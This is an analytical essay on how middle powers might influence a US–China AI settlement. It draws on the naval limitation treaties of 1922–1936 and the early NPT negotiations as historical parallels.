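No middle power alone can match the United States or China, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep some real choice over technology. One possibility is a jointly funded frontier developer, which the Leicht interview describes as an autonomous company that would hire leading engineers and give them enormous amounts of compute. Each government would appoint one official to deal with it. Treasuries would have to view the project as they view a warplane, as something they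 buy to have rather than to profit from.

Such a coalition could easily break up. Suppose two suppliers would each get 8 if they held out together for guaranteed access to frontier models, and 5 if each made a separate deal with Washington. If only one made a separate deal, it would get 9, because Washington would offer generous terms to split them, and the other would get 3. Each does better by dealing separately, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 8.

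Carney's warning about negotiating alone applies here, but the temptation to do so remains. The June cut-off may have helped his case by showing that a separate deal with Washington can be worth less than it seems. In the example, if each government expected a separate deal to bring it only 7 when the other held out, it would have a reason to hold out too, provided it trusted the other to do the same.

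Leicht and Ball (2026) would have middle powers focus instead on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *The Race Worth Winning*, their essay, also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that these countries do not control whether or how anyone builds frontier AI, but argues that they can compete, and even lead, at adapting it. They could pursue this strategy without confronting either power, though they would need continued access to good models.

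### Writing rules and refusing to enforce them

Middle powers could also try to influence developers through their own laws. European privacy law had this effect because many companies found it cheaper to rebuild their systems once, to European standards, than to run two versions. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement over whether AI law can do the same. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. The other argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign up will find it cheaper to follow them worldwide.

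The existing rules are mostly weak. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for four kinds of provision: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had at least three of the four. But only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Leicht concludes from the EU's difficulties that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI and leave the development of frontier models alone.

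This weakness could also hamper a US–China settlement. If the two powers wanted other countries to inspect data centres or report large training runs, many of those countries would first need new laws and officials empowered to enforce them. A government that disliked the terms could delay the bill or withhold money from the inspectors without openly refusing, and the United States and China would find it hard to tell reluctance from ordinary slowness.

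### When the leverage works

How much any of this helps depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie build four scenarios by varying how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of open-source or other cheap alternatives, a distance they call the "frontier premium". They conclude that controlling a chokepoint in the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

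The last column of the table applies their scenarios to the means of resistance described above.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Likely position of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Strong only for countries that supply something essential; open-weight models are a poor substitute |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Suppliers are still strong, and others have more time to bargain for access |
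| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Cut-offs do less harm, but countries must adapt quickly to benefit |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Cut-offs do little harm, and patient adoption pays |

In Chokepoint World, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June cut-off as the beginnings of such a regime, but the small gap Raschka found fits Transform or Die better. Which one fits may depend on the kind of AI. A business that wants a coding assistant has good alternatives to American models, while a security agency that wants the best hacking model has fewer.

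A settlement could change which scenario applies. If the United States and China slowed their own development but let companies keep publishing models, outsiders would catch up and the premium would shrink. If they also restricted chips and open-weight models, the premium could stay large, as in Tiered Access, with the two powers deciding who got which models and chips. The same slowdown could therefore strengthen or weaken the middle powers, depending on terms they might not help write.

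The American position gives middle powers some hope. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes middle powers and emerging economies as increasingly important partners, customers and suppliers, and predicts that the United States will have only a short time to shape the spread of AI. If so, the United States has reason to offer good terms soon. But these would mainly benefit the countries it most wants as partners, such as the Netherlands, and not those with much less to offer, such as Laos.

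### Why outsiders might accept less

Gideon Rachman, a Financial Times columnist, doubts that the middle powers can do much. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he describes smaller nations as "already dangerously dependent" and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to add to their problems. Carney could reply that dependence is the reason to act together, but the countries that most need a coalition may be the least able to bear the retaliation it would provoke.

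His doubts apply more to a plan for independence than to obstruction. Matching American and Chinese AI would take enormous amounts of money and compute, but a government can refuse a request for help without either. The Netherlands could make a global ban on chip sales unworkable even if it were too weak to build a frontier model.

A different reply is that outsiders should welcome any agreement that makes dangerous AI less likely, whoever writes it. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, points out that a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. He thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious but that doing nothing would be worse. On this argument, people in Kenya or Denmark benefit from better safeguards in American and Chinese models even if their governments did not attend the talks.

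The reply is strongest for narrow measures that do not disadvantage outsiders, such as better screening of requests for help with biological weapons. It is weaker for an agreement that also deprives outsiders of open-weight models or chips, because their governments would then have to weigh a safer world against a worse position in it.

If the reply is right, other countries would also be harder to persuade to join, because they would get the added safety without accepting inspections or giving up chip sales. The United States and China would have to offer them further benefits or threaten them with penalties. Offering a seat on the body that writes the rules would require the two powers to give up some control, and guaranteeing access to their models would undercut any attempt to stop those models from spreading.

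## What happened when Britain and the United States disagreed, 1927 to 1930

Other countries can obstruct a two-power settlement, and so can a disagreement between the two powers. Britain and the United States fell out over cruisers at Geneva in 1927. They reconciled in 1929, and in 1930 they and Japan accepted cruiser limits. These years are the best available test of whether the naval system depended on the two powers, because Japan wanted an agreement throughout, while relations between Britain and the United States went from hostile to friendly.

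### Seventy cruisers or 300,000 tons

The 1922 treaty let each navy build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and navies soon began building to that limit. In 1926 Britain had eleven 10,000-ton cruisers under construction, Japan had six and the United States had two. Congress wanted more, but President Calvin Coolidge did not want to pay for them. In February 1927 he invited the other four signatories to a conference. France and Italy refused, and the American magazine Time predicted that the remaining three could not seriously limit submarines without them.

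The Americans proposed to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain and the United States would each have between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers. The Americans believed Britain had already agreed to equality in these ships at Washington, where Balfour accepted a limit of 450,000 tons for auxiliary ships. But according to Hall, Balfour meant only the ships that accompanied the battle fleet, not the cruisers that patrolled trade routes. The two governments held no serious talks before the conference, so they did not clear up the misunderstanding.

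The British Admiralty wanted 70 cruisers, 25 for the battle fleet and 45 to protect trade. It expected 12 of the 45 to be refitting or refuelling at any moment. The other 33 would cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly 2,500 miles each. The Admiralty regarded the 45 as an absolute need, whatever the size of anyone else's navy. It also worked out what the other two navies should have, based on their battleships and the amount of shipping they had at sea:

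| Power | Cruisers for the fleet | Cruisers to protect trade | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| British Empire | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Japan | 15 | 6 | 21 |

With these figures, the United States would have had two thirds as many cruisers as Britain, and Japan would have had fewer than half of the 43 it had already built or begun.

No treaty could satisfy both the British and the American demands. Seventy cruisers within 300,000 tons would have averaged less than 4,300 tons each, and even the small cruiser the British defended at Geneva displaced about 6,000 tons.

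### Large guns and small guns

Britain had long trade routes and little money, so it wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns. The United States could afford larger ships and preferred fewer cruisers, with long range and 8-inch guns. The British argued that if a treaty limited only total tonnage, every navy would build the largest cruisers it could. They wanted a separate, stricter limit on large cruisers.

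American admirals thought they were already at a disadvantage. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture on the officers who advised the US Navy, explains their view that equal navies would not mean equal power at sea. Britain had bases all over the world and five times as many large merchant ships to convert into cruisers as the United States had. Since a converted merchant ship could carry 6-inch guns, a rule against new cruisers with 8-inch guns would have made the British merchant fleet more useful in a war.

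Hall finds two weaknesses in the British case. The greatest danger to British trade in the First World War had come from submarines, and the navy had needed destroyers rather than cruisers to fight them. Britain had also laid down fourteen cruisers with 8-inch guns since 1922, so the Americans had reason to be suspicious when it argued for smaller cruisers.

### Japan's attempts to mediate

On 5 July Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval adviser, said he could discuss up to 400,000 tons of cruisers but insisted on the right to 25 large ones. The next day the British announced that they needed 70 cruisers. Frank Kellogg, the US secretary of state, had seen estimates of 462,000 to 596,000 tons for the British total and said accepting such figures would make his government a "laughing stock". Jones's demand also surprised him, since the United States had planned only 18 large cruisers.

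Japan had proposed at the start that each navy keep its existing strength plus the ships it was already building. Its delegation, led by Admiral Saito, now suggested several ways out:

- The three powers could count cruisers and destroyers together, so that America's lead in destroyers would offset Britain's lead in cruisers.
- Britain could keep extra old cruisers outside the limits.
- If they could not agree on totals, they could agree on what each would build until 1931.

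By 17 July the British and Japanese delegates had worked out a compromise using the first two ideas. Britain and the United States would each have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, Japan would have 325,000, and each could keep another 25 per cent in old ships. Britain would have twelve 8-inch cruisers and Japan eight. William Bridgeman, the navy minister who led the British delegation, thought the Americans might accept.

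His government stopped him after Lord Beatty, the head of the navy, told ministers that the tonnage was too small, that Japan's share must not rise, and that Britain could not accept American equality in every class of ship. The Cabinet called its delegates home and then sent them back with a statement that equality with the United States could not be "an immutable principle". The Americans refused the delegates' revised offer, which limited new small cruisers to 6-inch guns. Japan returned to its idea of agreed building programmes, which neither Britain nor the United States wanted.

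The conference ended on 4 August with no agreement. Lord Cecil, the other leading British delegate, resigned from the Cabinet in protest. Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, said he could not understand why Britain wanted to expand its navy in peacetime. The Auckland Star (1927) blamed the Americans.

### A different partner

In 1928 Britain negotiated with France instead, and the two governments privately agreed to limit only cruisers with guns larger than 6 inches and submarines of more than 600 tons. Britain could then build as many small cruisers as it liked, and in return it stopped objecting to France's large reserve of trained soldiers. Britain told the United States about the naval terms but not about the concession on soldiers. The newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst then published a leaked French letter describing the negotiations.

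The plan failed after the Americans rejected it. It would have restricted the cruisers they wanted and left Britain's preferred type unlimited. In February 1929 the Senate voted 68 to 12 for a bill to build fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. American naval planners were also urging more work on plans for a war against Britain and Japan together.

### The yardstick

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and wanted to end the quarrel. In April Gibson proposed a "yardstick", a formula that would compare ships by age and gun size as well as tonnage, so that two navies with different kinds of cruiser could count as equal. Gibson told a British official that the formula was "ready in the President's safe", but nobody had written it.

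In June, Ramsay MacDonald became prime minister of a Labour government that had promised better relations with the United States. Some in London were already optimistic. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Armaments* (1929) reported a British correspondent's hope that if the two countries agreed, the other powers would follow with little difficulty.

Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, tried to write a yardstick himself. In Hall's example, a cruiser of 8,100 tons would count for as much as 9,000 tons of light cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers. The navy's General Board rejected the yardstick, arguing that cruisers and destroyers did different jobs and that no formula could predict what would happen in a battle. *Reduction of Sea Power*, a news report from that August, predicted that the yardstick would give a low value to cruisers that mainly policed the seas, which would have let Britain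 keep more of them.

In the meantime the politicians bargained over numbers of ships:

| Date in 1929 | Proposed by | British 8-inch | British 6-inch | American 8-inch | American 6-inch |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 29 July | MacDonald | 15 | 45 | 18 | up to 20 |
| 15 August | Stimson | 15 | 35 | 23 | 10 |
| 11 September | Hoover and Stimson | 15 | 35 | 21 | 15 |
| 6 October | Hoover, informally | 15 | 35 | 18 | 17 |

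MacDonald's first offer disappointed Stimson because it gave Britain 60 cruisers when it had only 52 in service. On 8 August MacDonald lowered the number to 50, which was 20 fewer than the British had demanded at Geneva. From then on the two governments argued mostly about how many large cruisers the United States should have.

MacDonald objected to 23 large cruisers for the United States because Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, which would have given it 16 to Britain's 15. If the Americans stopped at 18, Japan could claim only 13. Britain and the United States therefore could not settle their own numbers without considering Japan's.

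On 11 September Hoover summoned the General Board to the White House. The admirals wanted 339,000 tons of cruisers, exactly the British total, and Hoover angrily told them to apply a yardstick and come back with less. They made some allowance for the age of the ships and reluctantly agreed to about 315,000 tons. The yardstick helped Hoover justify a bargain but did not produce one. The two governments now disagreed only about whether the United States should build three of its ships as large cruisers or build about four smaller ones instead.

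### The weekend at Rapidan

MacDonald visited the United States in October and spent a weekend with Hoover at the president's camp on the Rapidan River in Virginia. Hoover hinted that he could accept 18 large cruisers and 17 smaller ones, but wanted to keep the figures secret until the conference.

They also talked about older disputes. Hoover wanted ships carrying food to be free from interference in wartime. MacDonald's colleagues in London opposed this because Britain relied on blockade. By his own account, Hoover also offered to buy Bermuda, Trinidad and British Honduras as part of a settlement of Britain's war debts. MacDonald did not take up the offer.

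Hoover and MacDonald (1929), in *Joint Statement Following Meetings With British Prime Minister MacDonald*, announced "a parity of fleets, category by category". They said the obstacles between their countries "seem now substantially removed", but that they could not complete an agreement without the other naval powers. Some people suspected they had gone further. Two days later, according to *Pooled Navies*, Stimson had to deny that the two countries had agreed to combine their fleets to keep the peace.

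Britain sent invitations to France, Italy and Japan on 7 October, after the State Department revised the draft several times. By then the two governments had agreed on equality, 50 cruisers for Britain and most of the American list, but not on the last three American ships or the other powers' shares. This partly passes the timing test, which is a better result than in 1921.

### The cruiser terms of 1930

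The London conference opened in January 1930. The American delegates accepted 18 large cruisers within about two weeks, although one of their naval advisers, Admiral Jones, disowned the plan. Another adviser, Captain Van Keuren, argued that two or more 6-inch cruisers could beat an 8-inch cruiser at close range because they fired faster and were easier to manoeuvre. The head of the British navy still said that Britain needed 70 cruisers but would accept 50 for a strictly limited period.

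The treaty, signed on 22 April, set these limits for the two navies:

| Power | Number of 8-inch cruisers | Tonnage of 8-inch cruisers | Tonnage of smaller-gun cruisers | Total cruiser tonnage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| British Empire | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |

The United States could also give up any of its last three large cruisers and build 15,166 tons of smaller ones in place of each. If it exchanged all three, its total would rise to about 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. This exchange rate made a ton of large cruiser worth about a ton and a half of small cruiser, the closest the two governments came to an agreed yardstick.

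### How much depended on the pair

The failure at Geneva is good evidence that Britain and the United States could block new limits by disagreeing. Japan offered compromises and still could not get a treaty. The plan that Britain and France supported in 1928 is further evidence, because it was useless once the United States refused it.

Japan's willingness depended on its share of the tonnage, however. The July 1927 compromise would have allowed it 65 per cent of Britain's tonnage, and Beatty objected to that as well as to equality with the Americans. Even if Britain and the United States had agreed about cruisers that summer, they might still have quarrelled with Japan over its share.

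It is harder to say how much of the success in 1930 was due to the reconciliation between Britain and the United States, which Hall calls "an essential prerequisite" for further limits. Hoover and MacDonald were both keener on disarmament than their predecessors, and both wanted to save money. Congress had approved fifteen cruisers, so Britain faced a real American building programme if the talks failed. These changes help explain why the two countries agreed, so the changes are compatible with the view that Anglo-American agreement made the treaty possible.

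Other changes might have helped even if Britain and the United States had stayed on bad terms. Japan had a new government that wanted to cut spending. Politicians had also taken over much of the bargaining from naval officers. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* attributes this shift to what governments learned from Geneva. With only two conferences to compare, we cannot separate the effects of all these changes.

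The 1922 limits survived the quarrel. Neither country could legally end the treaty before the end of 1936, and neither had much reason to want to, since battleships were expensive and the quarrel was about cruisers. At Geneva the British proposed tighter limits on battleships. So existing limits could last at least a few years while the two countries were on bad terms, although they had to agree before the system could be extended.

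The events of 1927 to 1930 don't settle whether the system could have worked without Japan, because no signatory left in those years. The nearest test came in March 1930, when the talks with Japan were going slowly. Stimson, with MacDonald's agreement, let the Japanese know that Britain and the United States might sign a treaty on their own. In Hall's view, this threat made Japan give way, although the terms on offer were by then fairly generous. Britain and the United States could hardly have made the threat in 1927, when they had no agreement of their own to sign. Because Japan accepted, they never found out whether a two-power treaty would have lasted while Japan built warships without limits.

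## How France, Italy and Japan responded to lower limits, 1921 to 1936

France and Italy attended the London conference of 1930 but refused the treaty's limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so this time the three larger powers, Britain, the United States and Japan, agreed to limits that applied only to themselves.

In 1922 Britain had wanted all five powers to sign, because it did not want to be the only European power with a limited fleet. For battleships, there was little danger in France staying out. In Goldstein and Maurer, Maurer argues that the three larger powers would probably have reached a settlement even if France had left, since only an unlikely French building programme could have upset the ratios. Smaller ships were a more serious worry because France and Italy could afford them. Britain still needed both countries to restrain their building, even though it could do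 without their signatures. The London treaty therefore let each of the three larger powers exceed its limits if building by an outside country threatened its security.

### Battleships that France did not plan to build

When Briand yielded to Hughes's threat in December 1921 and accepted 175,000 tons, he gave up very little. Blatt shows from the French naval archives that the navy had already made battleships a low priority. In 1919 its staff thought that the most likely enemy was Italy, Germany or both, and that the navy's main task would be to protect the ships bringing colonial troops from North Africa to France. In September 1920 the staff saw "no urgent necessity" for more battleships, since France was 25 per cent ahead of Italy, and asked for cruisers instead.

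On 26 December 1921 the national defence council met in Paris. Gabriel Guist'hau, the navy minister, said he would not "spend one centime" on building the 175,000 tons. Briand regretted that nobody had told him earlier, because he could have traded battleships for smaller ships. The navy was demanding 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, and Briand pressed Guist'hau on whether the navy meant to build them. Guist'hau called the figures indispensable, and the Cabinet told its delegates in Washington to accept nothing less.

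This was about double what France had in those classes, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Armaments Limitation* (1922). The naval staff wanted totals that Italy could not afford to match. Britain, which had hoped to abolish submarines, responded by refusing any limit on the surface ships it would need to hunt them. The conference then gave up on totals for auxiliary ships. France had no part in writing the ratio, but its demand, helped by Britain's wish for cruisers, removed a large part of Hughes's plan.

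The demand also frightened the British. The New Zealand Herald's *Arms of France* (1922) reported that Lord Lee read to the conference extracts from articles by a French staff officer, who defended German submarine warfare and looked forward to the overthrow of British naval power. Admiral de Bon, the chief French naval adviser, called the work a monstrosity and disowned it. In London, Admiral Ballard warned that 90,000 tons of submarines could make the Channel more dangerous for British capital ships than the Germans had made the North Sea. France later did not ratify the separate treaty on submarines and poison gas, so it never took effect.

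### Eighteen months to ratify

Briand's government fell in January 1922, partly because of the Washington conference. His successor, Raymond Poincaré, had joked that Briand opened his suitcase on his return and "loyally showed that it was empty". Poincaré now had to persuade parliament to approve the conference's treaties.

He was slow to seek ratification. In December 1922 The Press' *Ratification by France* reported that he had considered reservations, dropped them and planned a vote in January, but parliament adjourned in April without voting. The Dominion's *Naval Defence* (1923) quoted a French naval expert who said the treaty disarmed France and was a humiliation it could not accept. In private, however, French naval officers described the belief that France had made grave sacrifices as an "error".

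The Chamber of Deputies finally approved the treaty in July 1923 by 460 votes to 106, Time reported, but only until the end of 1936. In the debate, the rivals Briand and Poincaré agreed that France remained free to build light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines, according to *Limitation of Navies* (1923). Poincaré also attached a reservation stating that the ratios did not express the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship.

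France had found it hard to influence the ratio while Hughes, Balfour and Kato were negotiating it, but could easily delay the treaty afterwards by not ratifying it. UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* records that the treaty came into force on 17 August 1923, the day France ratified it and eighteen months after the signing. The delay also held up the Nine-Power agreements on China, according to Time. *The Naval Treaty* reported that American officials had feared French changes would send the naval treaty back to the Senate.

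### Why France declined in 1927

Coolidge's invitation to Geneva brought a long refusal, which the American ambassador cabled home. Herrick's telegram *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State* (1927) gives the French government's reasons:

- The League of Nations was already preparing a general disarmament conference, with American help. A separate meeting of five powers would weaken the League and offend the principle that states were equal.
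- Few countries owned battleships, so a few could reasonably settle their number. Every navy had light vessels.
- Each state should have one total tonnage to divide among types of ship as it liked, and nobody should limit navies without considering armies and air forces.
- At a conference in Rome in 1924, states that had not been at Washington had refused to adopt its principles even for battleships.

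The other states at Rome had seen the Washington terms and turned them down, which is a serious objection to any plan in which a few leading powers agree first and expect others to follow. The demand for a single tonnage total was more self-interested, because it would have let France put nearly all its tonnage into cruisers and submarines.

### Italy's equality with France

Italy came to Washington expecting much less than it got. Sullivan writes that the Italian admirals wanted equality with France, but ministers thought this unrealistic. They hoped for a navy 90 per cent the size of the French one and would have settled for 80.

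On 21 November Carlo Schanzer, who led the Italian delegation, offered Briand a bargain in which Italy would stop asking France to reduce its army if France accepted naval equality. If Briand refused, Schanzer would do his best to embarrass France in front of the American public. In Sullivan's account, Briand accepted two days later. Briand said he had agreed only not to object to equality in battleships, after de Bon told him it would do no harm as long as the question of smaller ships stayed open. France and Italy therefore left Washington with different ideas of what they had settled.

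The Italian government had good reason to be pleased, since it did not have to scrap any battleships while Britain had to scrap twenty. Schanzer and his colleagues also hoped that being helpful would earn American financial aid. In November 1925 the United States let Italy repay its war debt over 62 years at 0.4 per cent interest, and within four days the Morgan bank lent the Italian government $100 million. Sullivan gives the delegates at Washington some of the credit. But four years had passed and Benito Mussolini had taken power, so it is hard to treat the money as a side payment for signing.

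The French resented equality with Italy for practical reasons as well as out of pride. Italy could keep its whole fleet in the Mediterranean, but France also had to defend an Atlantic coast and the world's second largest colonial empire. With equal totals, Italy would therefore have what Briand called "real superiority in the Mediterranean". The French also thought it unfair to use existing fleets as the baseline. White (1969), in *The French Navy and the Washington Conference*, explains that the French navy was far weaker in 1918 than in 1914 because the army had needed the money to fight Germany.

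French leaders accepted equality in principle while trying to set the totals so high that Italy could never reach them. Blatt calls this "the parity that meant superiority". Italy's national income was only about two thirds of France's, and the plan might have worked if Mussolini had not been willing to tax Italians so heavily. From the early 1920s to 1939, Italy spent about 11 per cent more on its navy than France did. Sullivan's figures show how nearly it caught up:

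| | France (tons) | Italy (tons) | Italy as a share of France |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All warships, built or building, autumn 1921 | 449,000 | 351,000 | 78% |
| Capital ship limit under the treaty | 175,000 | 175,000 | 100% |
| Warships begun or rebuilt, 1922 to 1940 | 775,000 | 672,000 | 87% |

The quarrel between France and Italy made further limits almost impossible. Italy would accept a low total as long as France had the same one, while the French naval staff wanted to stay 25 per cent ahead. If a treaty gave Italy 300,000 tons, France would want 375,000, and Italy would then claim 375,000 as well. An interwar pamphlet, *Relations Between France and Italy*, said this "Mediterranean impasse" had obstructed every discussion of arms limits up to then. It kept both countries out of the main limits of 1930. *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* (Engvig, 2016) adds that French delegates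 signed the London treaty but their government never ratified it.

### Britain's bargain with Germany

Germany had no part in the Washington system because the peace treaty of 1919 already restricted its navy. In 1929 it revealed a new kind of cruiser with 11-inch guns. According to Engvig, France designed two fast battleships to catch the German ships, Italy and Germany began larger battleships in reply, and France then began even larger ones. Arguments about the French and Italian shares of the ratio had not prepared either country for this competition.

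In June 1935 Britain made an agreement without France that let Germany, the country France feared most, build its fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. That would allow Germany 183,750 tons of capital ships, slightly more than the 175,000 tons France had accepted for itself in 1922. French naval planners had aimed to stay 25 per cent ahead of Germany as well as Italy, so the agreement threatened both France's security and its pride.

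### The Japanese navy after Washington

Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and began to carry out the treaty, which ended many officers' careers. The Naval Academy's intake that year was less than a fifth of the previous year's. According to Asada, three of the young officers involved in the assassination of a prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

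Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and nobody else had the authority to hold the navy to his policy. Kato Kanji, who had wept over the 60 per cent ratio, was vice-chief of the Naval General Staff. Earlier that year he had helped to produce a national defence policy that treated war with the United States as inevitable. Later, as commander of the fleet, he tried to make up for having fewer ships with relentless night exercises. After four cruisers collided in the dark in August 1927, with 120 casualties, he told his commanders to train even harder.

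His side did not control policy throughout the 1920s. In 1928 a navy committee found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it limited two countries that could outbuild Japan. Yet it still insisted on 70 per cent in auxiliary ships. During the Geneva talks of 1927, the navy's vice-minister, Osumi Mineo, had ordered the Japanese delegates to withdraw their 65 per cent compromise.

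### The London terms and the crisis in Tokyo

Japan went to London in 1930 with three aims. In March the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, worked out a compromise that came close to two of them:

| Japan's aim | Terms of the compromise |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent of American auxiliary tonnage overall | 69.75 per cent |
| 70 per cent in cruisers with 8-inch guns | 60 per cent, but just over 70 per cent in practice until 1936 |
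| 78,000 tons of submarines | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |

The cruiser terms depended on the United States delaying some of its ships. The treaty allowed the United States 180,000 tons of large cruisers and Japan 108,000, or 60 per cent as much. But the Americans promised not to finish three of their eighteen ships while the treaty lasted. That left them with fifteen ships, or 150,000 tons, and Japan with 72 per cent of the American tonnage.

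Wakatsuki Reijiro, the former prime minister who led the delegation, thought Japan would get no better terms. Matsudaira had warned Tokyo that if it held out, Britain and the United States would sign a treaty by themselves. The admirals were furious. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the terms to a pie crust with no filling. He said losing a third of the planned submarines would make it harder for Japan to capture the Philippines and to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific. When a finance ministry official in London brought up the cost of a naval race, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku threatened to hit him.

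Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise anyway. Emperor Hirohito had told him on 27 March to make every effort to conclude the treaty, and his government wanted to cut spending. Opponents then accused the Cabinet of violating the "right of supreme command". They argued that the emperor commanded the armed forces through the military staffs, so ministers could not settle the fleet's size against the naval staff's advice. In November an assassin fatally wounded Hamaguchi.

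The treaty survived in the short term, but its supporters lost control of the navy. In July 1930 the Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed any extension of the London limits beyond 1936. Osumi became navy minister in 1933 and forced out several senior officers who had defended the treaties. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. At a second conference in London it demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and when they refused, its delegates walked out in January 1936.

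The reaction was calm. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that British and American leaders were sure they could win a naval race, and that the Washington Post wrote that there was "no cause for excitement". In March Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the total tonnage of any fleet. This is the clearest result of the dependence test so far. Nobody could preserve the ratios without Japan in 1936, although three powers had set total limits without France and Italy in 1930.

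### Resentment, Manchuria and the Depression

Some evidence suggests that Japanese resentment of the ratio helped destroy the system. Saito Makoto, who had led Japan's delegation to Geneva and was prime minister in 1933, traced the navy's turmoil that year to Kato Kanji's hatred of what Kato Tomosaburo had done at Washington. The Naval Review also describes a split between officers who valued the treaty's protection and officers who could not bear an inferior position, and says that the second group's victory contributed to the collapse.

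But Kato Kanji was just as angry in 1922 and 1930, when he lost, so his anger does not explain why his allies were winning by 1934.

The Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China, in 1931 better explains the timing. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 as part of a wider settlement that included the Four-Power and Nine-Power treaties. Once Japan broke with the United States and Britain over China, its leaders had more reason to expect American opposition and less reason to rely on promises of consultation. The Naval Review counts Japan's aggression in China among the main causes of tension between the three powers.

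Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, puts more weight on the Depression. He compares the American economy to a storage battery that powered all the international arrangements of the 1920s until it ran down. This explanation partly fits Japan, because Kato Tomosaburo had defended the treaty partly by arguing that national strength depended on industry and trade. That argument must have been harder to make after trade collapsed. But the Depression also made warships harder to afford, so it cannot by itself explain why Japan chose to build more of them.

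New technology explains Japan's response to the limits better than a change in its naval aims does. The navy's war plan of 1918 already began with the capture of the American base on Luzon, in the Philippines. But a Japanese staff study of 1929 found that the new 10,000-ton cruisers had the range to link America's scattered Pacific outposts, so Japan was losing the security that distance had given it. The freeze on fortifications could not prevent that loss.

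France bitterly resented its treatment but did not leave. Blatt concludes that it lost prestige at Washington and "little else", since it could still build the fleet it wanted. Its real fear was Germany. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to defend France against a German attack, but the promise lapsed. Better seats at the conference would have soothed French feelings, but only a new guarantee would have dealt with the danger from Germany. Blatt suggests that a joint guarantee, offered in exchange for limits on light ships and submarines, would at least have given the French a difficult choice. Lloyd George discussed something similar with Briand but offered little.

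Pride and security are harder to separate in Japan's case, but the tonnage figures help. Japan's capital ship limit was 315,000 tons. The 70 per cent that its navy had long said it needed for defence would have been 367,500 tons, about one and a half new battleships more. Equality meant 525,000 tons, which was 157,500 more than the navy had said it needed for defence. Kato Kanji had written in February 1930 that the issue was "no longer our naval power per se but our national prestige and credibility". He also had military reasons by then for thinking that even 70 per cent was too low, so the demand for equality was not only about pride.

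Britain and the United States had granted Japan close to 70 per cent in 1930, at least for a few years. Equality was much harder to grant, for the same reason that France objected to equality with Italy: Japan could keep its whole fleet in one ocean, while Britain and the United States had to divide theirs. Admiral Hilary Jones had told the Japanese in 1927 that even half the American tonnage would make them practically equal in their own waters.

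## How the United States and the Soviet Union wrote treaties for others to sign

Britain and the United States were rivals in the 1920s, but neither had much reason to expect war with the other. The United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons to use against each other, yet they also drafted treaties together and asked other countries to sign them. The most important was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to have nuclear weapons. It reflects the common interest that encouraged Kissinger and Allison.

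Ireland took the lead at the United Nations in 1959 in seeking a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, before either superpower took up the idea, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, joining the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want nuclear weapons.

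The negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. Eight of its members, including India, Brazil and Mexico, belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. China had no seat, and France refused to take the one it had. France is not on the committee's list of governments from its opening in 1962.

### The dispute over NATO nuclear sharing

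The two superpowers first had to agree on what the treaty would mean for West Germany. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that several NATO countries would own and crew together. This would have given West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without giving it nuclear weapons of its own. The Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in 1941, wanted to keep West Germany well away from nuclear weapons.

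The first American and Soviet drafts, from August and September 1965, differed sharply on whether allies could share nuclear weapons. The American draft would have allowed a shared force as long as it did not create a new independent power to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft would have stopped non-nuclear states from getting any share in owning or controlling the weapons, even through an alliance.

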